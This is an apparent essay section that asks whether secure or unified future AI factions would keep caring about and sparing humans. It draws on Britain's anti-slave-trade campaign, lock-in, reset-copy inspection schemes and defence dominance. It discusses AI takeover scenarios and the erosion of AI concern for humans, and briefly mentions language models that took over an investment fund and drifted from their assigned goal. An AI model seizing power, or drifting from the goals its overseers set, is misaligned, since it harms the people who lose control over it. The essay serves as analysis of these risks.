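Human history offers some evidence on whether security makes the powerful more generous. Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, during the Napoleonic Wars, and then spent 60 years trying to stop everyone else's. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Kaufmann and Pape chose this case because they consider it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They estimate that Britain lost about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, along with about 5,000 lives, mostly to disease.

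Very little of this was government spending. Diplomacy, courts and naval patrols took about 0.05% of national income, and compensation to slave owners took another 0.09%. Most of the loss was business that Britain gave up, much of it to competitors. British ships had carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805. Britain's share of the world's sugar production fell from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. So a great power can keep up a moral policy that helps its rivals, at least when it has the world's strongest navy.

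#### Whether security made the difference

The timing of British abolition partly supports the idea that slack makes generosity easier. The House of Commons voted to end the slave trade in 1792, but the House of Lords put the bill aside. Then war with revolutionary France made conservatives fear that any reform would bring revolution to Britain, and abolition bills failed repeatedly until 1805. In October 1805 the Royal Navy destroyed much of the French and Spanish fleet at Trafalgar. Parliament passed a partial ban in 1806 and a complete one in 1807.

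Kaufmann and Pape point out that, besides the victory at Trafalgar, the fear of revolution had faded and a government more favorable to abolition took office in 1806. The war that followed is a poor test of how much extra Britain would sacrifice for abolition, since until 1814 Britain was fighting nearly all the other slave-trading nations and would have attacked their ships anyway.

The later campaign gives clearer evidence, because Britain faced both weak and strong opponents. It began searching Portuguese ships without permission in 1839 and Brazilian ships in 1845. In 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships there. But it suspended a search agreement with France in 1845 after French protests. It also backed down twice when the United States objected, in 1841 over checks on ships flying the American flag and in 1858 over patrols near Cuba. British voters and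 politicians cared no less about slaves on American ships, but the Royal Navy held back when pressing the matter might have led to war with a serious rival, much as premise 2 would predict.

Even so, Britain continued its patrols during the Opium Wars and the Crimean War, according to research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan described in *The British War on Slavery* (2025) on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols used more than 14% of the fleet.

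#### Where the will came from

By the middle of the 18th century, most Britons already thought slavery was immoral, but until the 1780s hardly anyone campaigned against the slave trade or slavery in the colonies. This situation should worry defenders of premise 5 most, because Britain was rich and powerful enough to act on a widespread but weak concern long before it did.

Kaufmann and Pape trace the change to Protestant groups outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a wider corruption and feared that God would punish the whole country for it. These groups were a minority, but elections were so close that both main parties needed their votes. Gwee and Tan put more weight on conviction, because they studied Parliament's votes on ending the patrols and found that members supported keeping them mainly for ideological reasons. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since close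 elections gave power to people who already cared a great deal.

A single AI with a weak concern would have no such campaigners to push it into acting. A coalition of AIs might, if one member cared strongly about humans and the others needed its support. Britain's concern was also far stronger than the weak concern considered here. Britain gave up 1.8% of its national income, which is about 18,000 times as much as a millionth, and an AI would have to give up much less than a millionth to spare humans in peacetime.

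Most secure countries have been much less generous. Kaufmann and Pape report that from 1975 to 1996, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of their national product in development aid without commercial conditions. That is an eighth of what Britain lost by opposing the slave trade, although these countries were far richer than Britain had been. Still, it is more than two million times the share, roughly a billionth, that an AI would probably have to give up to spare humans. The countries also gave this aid to people who had little power to demand it.

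## Whether unity arrives before concern is lost, and whether it lasts

A secure AI can spare humans out of concern only if it still cares about them when it becomes secure. Competition often ends in unity, as when the warring states of ancient China became a single empire in 221 BC. The winner's concern for humans therefore depends on how it won and how much competition came first.

### Three orders of events

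One AI might gain a decisive lead before it has a serious rival. If AIs doubled their strength every month, a six-month head start would make the leader 64 times as strong as the runner-up. An AI could also take the route that *How to make the future better* describes for a country or company, which is to claim the solar system's unowned resources first, gain about a billion times the energy of the sunlight reaching Earth, and then outgrow everyone else without fighting.

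Such an AI would have faced little competition from other AIs, and it would have no rival whose reactions gave it a reason to change its goals. It would therefore care about humans about as much as it did after training. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space*, a 2026 post, grants that ruthless strategies would probably win a Malthusian contest among AIs picked at random from all possible designs. But developers will try only a tiny part of that range, so the first superintelligence will probably be a recognizable descendant of today's models. If so, we may learn more about this AI from experiments on today's models than from evolutionary theory, though an AI that seizes power may care less about humans than an average one.

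Rivals might instead reach a binding agreement early. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit everyone only while nobody knows how the future will turn out. The summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, adds that deals made in ignorance tend to reflect mutual benefit, while later ones tend to reflect bargaining power. Both papers are about deals made before or during the rise of AGI, but the reasoning also fits AI factions.

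Suppose a war between two equal factions would destroy a tenth of all resources and give the rest to the winner. Each expects 45% on average, so both gain by splitting everything equally. If they wait until one has a 90% chance of winning, that faction expects 81% from war and will accept no less. A settlement would then give the weaker faction between 9% and 19%. If the weaker faction is the one that cares about humans, even 9% of everything is far more than it would need to trade for a promise to spare them. The greater danger of waiting is that by then humans are dead, or the faction has stopped caring about them.

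The last possibility is a long struggle with one winner. It gives AIs the most time to change and the strongest reasons to build ruthless successors.

| Order of events | Selection before security | Deliberate goal change before security | Concern the winner could still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early decisive lead | Little, apart from developers choosing among models | Little reason for it | Whatever training left |
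| Early binding agreement | A few generations | Some, if rivals could already see one another's goals | A mixture of what the members care about |
| Long struggle | Many generations, or hardly any if the same few factions fight throughout | The strongest reasons | Concern that the winner protected or arranged to restore, or none |

A long war between two AIs that never replace themselves might change their goals less than a short one in which both build successors every week, though the long war would be worse for the people living through it.

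### Tyre's two conditions

Eli Tyre expects natural selection among AIs to wear away any slight concern for humans. For that concern to lead AIs to spare humans, Tyre says, the early AIs from which the later AI civilization descends must have cared at least a tiny amount, and AIs must have learned to coordinate well enough to stop natural selection before many generations of AIs had built other AIs.

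The first condition depends on which AIs the later ones descend from. It fails if, for example, six of the first ten AIs care about humans but every later AI descends from the other four. The second depends on how soon a line of AIs stops losing its concern by accident. In the earlier example, each redesign had a 1% chance of causing that loss. A line that prevents such accidents after ten redesigns has a 90% chance of still caring, while one that takes 500 has less than a 1% chance.

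Tyre would be moderately surprised if superintelligent AIs never learned to coordinate. They might merge their goals, or hand decisions to a program that all of them had checked. He is unsure how many generations would pass before they did. He also allows two exceptions. A single AI might get a decisive lead, or patient AIs might compete as hard as any others and put off acting on their values until they could make secure agreements.

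Even if AIs united before losing their concern for humans, and stayed united, they could still leave humans out of their agreement to stop competing, particularly if the AIs that cared about humans had little bargaining power.

### A protected Earth

Raymond Arnold, who posts as Raemon, made a similar argument about timing in October 2025. His scenario of fairly kind AIs and a protected Earth resembles the science fiction novel *Accelerando*. Something like property rights exists, but ordinary people are too slow to take part in the AIs' trading. Trouble starts once the AIs have used up everything in the solar system except Earth.

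By the earlier figures, an industry that doubled every year would use all the Sun's light in about 44 years, and one that doubled every month would do so in under four. The Earth would then be a tempting target, because it has about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets and taking it apart would require roughly the energy the Sun gives off in a week. The estimate that sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources counts distant galaxies among those resources. To factions competing over building material in one solar system, the Earth would be worth far more than a billionth of the total.

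Arnold therefore thinks the AIs that still care about humans would have to agree on a permanent safeguard early. AIs would think so much faster than people that a one-year delay might be hundreds or thousands of years of subjective time for them.

Fast thinking alone does not cause fast selection, though. If factions double in size every month, one that diverts 1% of its investment to humans falls from half of all resources to about 48% in a year. Redesign is a greater threat to concern for humans. Suppose AIs experience 1,000 subjective years in that year and redesign themselves every ten subjective years, or 100 times. If each redesign has a 1% chance of removing the concern, only 37% of the AIs still have it at the end, compared with 99% if the chance is 0.01%. A year's delay in reaching unity would therefore matter most among AIs that redesigned themselves often and carelessly.

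Arnold has another worry that does not depend on speed. AIs might keep caring about humans but not mind whether their successors do. They would then see no reason to spend resources on a safeguard, and concern for humans could end with them.

One reader replied that planning so far ahead could make things worse. Somebody who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet, so any detailed plan for a good future would have failed. The reader also feared that a power strong enough to impose a permanent safeguard would be cruel and inescapable. Arnold agreed that nobody can plan such a path in detail, but thinks people can see that some paths end badly. The steam engine example is a good argument against a human blueprint, but a weaker one against an agreement among AIs that could foresee much more than people in 1712 could.

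### Competition inside a unified order

In the ForeCast podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith says that if competition has really ended, we may only need to worry about the selection that happened before then. But it is hard to say what ending competition would involve. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires only that nobody can threaten the highest authority, so plenty of rivalry could exist beneath it.

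Suppose a unified order divides its computing power equally among 1,000 departments. One of them always exaggerates its needs and grows 2% a year faster than the rest. After about 350 years it has half of the computing power, even without an outside enemy. Copies of the same AI could compete too. If the order runs more copies of whichever version finishes its work fastest, versions that skip safety checks for humans may become the most common.

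An order with no outside rival can correct this without risking defeat by one. If it reset every department's budget once a decade, the greedy department would never get more than about 22% ahead of the others. A faction at war might keep the greedy department because that department won battles.

#### Copies that never have time to change

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman describes a stronger method. He uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related uploads who will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. His talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the idea to intelligent programs in general.

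The group tests one mind thoroughly, saves it, and makes as many copies as it needs for its army, police and offices. It deletes each copy after a short time, before experience can change the copy's values, and starts a fresh one from the same saved state. Such a copy could watch each of the other residents.

The same method could help rivals enforce a treaty:

1. Each side supplies copies of its own minds for joint inspection teams.
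2. The inspectors run inside a program whose code everyone can read and that protects them from tampering.
3. All of them see the same sensor data, and any of them can raise the alarm.
4. They send only short, public messages, which leaves little room for hidden codes.
5. The program regularly returns them to an earlier saved state, so they forget any secrets they have seen.

A faction that cared only slightly about humans would refuse inspections under an agreement to spare them if those inspections might help its enemy. Admitting inspectors who would remember nothing useful to that enemy partly solves this problem. The rivals could turn such a treaty into a singleton by adding more members.

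But self-sacrifice also makes war easier. Shulman imagines a surprise attack that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would find that terrible. A superorganism might go ahead, because it could replace its losses with new copies running on captured hardware, but any humans killed in either territory could not be replaced this way.

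Shulman expects uploads to try to form a singleton if they can, partly to escape competition that pushes them into risky changes to their own minds. They would have to form one before spreading too far into space. He warns that their values might already have become inhuman by then.

#### What resetting cannot fix

A freshly reset copy lacks everything the last one learned. The order could pass on notes, but notes can change behavior too, as they did when language models took over an investment fund and continued its drift from the assigned goal. Improving the original is also risky. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, an online discussion, one participant doubts that a large mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it. If they can't, the order could not be sure that upgrading its AIs' skills would leave their concern for humans unchanged.

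The same participant thinks a galactic federation could tolerate a few rebels, as long as they were too weak to threaten it. But such rebels might still be able to kill humans, for example by releasing a plague on Earth, so the federation would have to protect humans as well as itself.

### Fixing values for the long term

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) defines a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterward. Suppose there is an even chance that the AIs ruling the distant future will care about humans. The end of the war would lock in their concern if it raised that chance to 99%, and their indifference if it lowered the chance to 1%. Lock-in therefore helps humans only if the concern survives until the war ends.

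Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) summarizes how a dominant power could keep a constitution in force over time. The power would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and give it control of the police and the military. It would store copies of the AGI in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goal. Two powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey the treaty.

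The method does not have to be perfect at first. A government that can keep power for ten years might use them to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity." If an order has a 10% chance of losing its concern for humans each decade, the chance that the concern lasts 1,000 years is about 1 in 38,000. But if the risk is 10% in the first ten years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and keeps halving each time the period doubles, the concern has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

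#### Carlsmith's doubts

Carlsmith is not sure that such lasting commitments are possible. Rivals would have to sign their treaties before all major technologies exist, when the next invention might still let somebody break them. People often assume that lasting commitments will be possible once those technologies exist, which would be too late for these treaties.

A unified order would also have to deal with AIs that want growth for its own sake. It could ban building them, but other AIs might still come to want the same thing. Carlsmith says the most pessimistic people see competition at every level where things vary and some spread more than others. Stopping all of it would take a kind of "fractal totalitarianism," with control inside every department and perhaps inside every mind. He does not think an order would need to go that far. Present economies allow many kinds of competition and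 forbid a few, such as armed robbery.

He is also uneasy about whether anyone should want this control. It could produce a stagnant civilization that never corrects its moral mistakes, and he dislikes treating whole groups of agents as pests to prevent. For people living under misaligned AIs, locking in the AIs' values would preserve the AIs' mistakes about what humans want, but the AIs might lose their concern for humans if those values can change. The order could reduce this conflict by locking in only a narrow rule, such as keeping people alive and leaving the Earth to them, and letting everything else change.

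### Security without unity

Rivals might not need to unite if defense were so much easier than attack that an attacker had to spend several times as much as the defender to win. The table gives the share of its resources a faction must then put into defense to be safe from a rival that spends everything on attacking it.

| How much an attacker must spend for each unit of defense | Share needed against an equal rival | Share needed against a rival ten times as rich |
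|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 100% | More than it has |
| 10 units | 10% | 100% |
| 100 units | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 units | 0.1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, both factions have nearly as much slack as a lone ruler would. Each could spare humans without risking defeat, so premise 2, that kind factions lose ground to rivals, would no longer hold. This is one of the best objections to the claim that humans need a unified order.

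Forethought suggests that star systems might be this easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a shorter version of the paper, objected that several undying powers with conflicting values might fight until one wiped out another, which would bring natural selection back. That seems right if attacks sometimes succeed, but if they almost never do, slower-growing powers keep what they have. One of Arnold's readers pointed out that humans would too. Arnold doubts that any defense would hold against a rival who owned whole galaxies, and the last column shows why the rival's wealth matters.

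Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The commenter on Carlsmith's talk who thought defense would probably win in space also gave reasons why it might not. The most efficient structures might be huge and unable to dodge attacks, and some weapons might destroy territory without capturing it. The most extreme example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The commenter gave about a 40% chance that anyone could ever cause it. A faction would rarely gain from using it, but one that wanted destruction, or could convince others that it did, would be very hard to defend against.

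Even if distant stars were easy to defend, that protection would also come late for humans, because the factions could fight on Earth first. In such a war, their machines would be close together, and people would be much easier to hit than a bunker full of computers. If defense were easy on Earth too, it would protect factions indifferent to humans as well as those that cared about them, so a caring faction could not rescue people from a rival's territory by force.

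A faction that cared only slightly about humans might be able to keep them safe by trading for their planet. If it owned a galaxy of 100 billion stars and valued human survival at one millionth of everything it owned, it would give up as many as 100,000 stars to keep humans alive, and few factions would refuse that offer for one planet. But the humans would have to survive until the factions were rich enough to make the trade.
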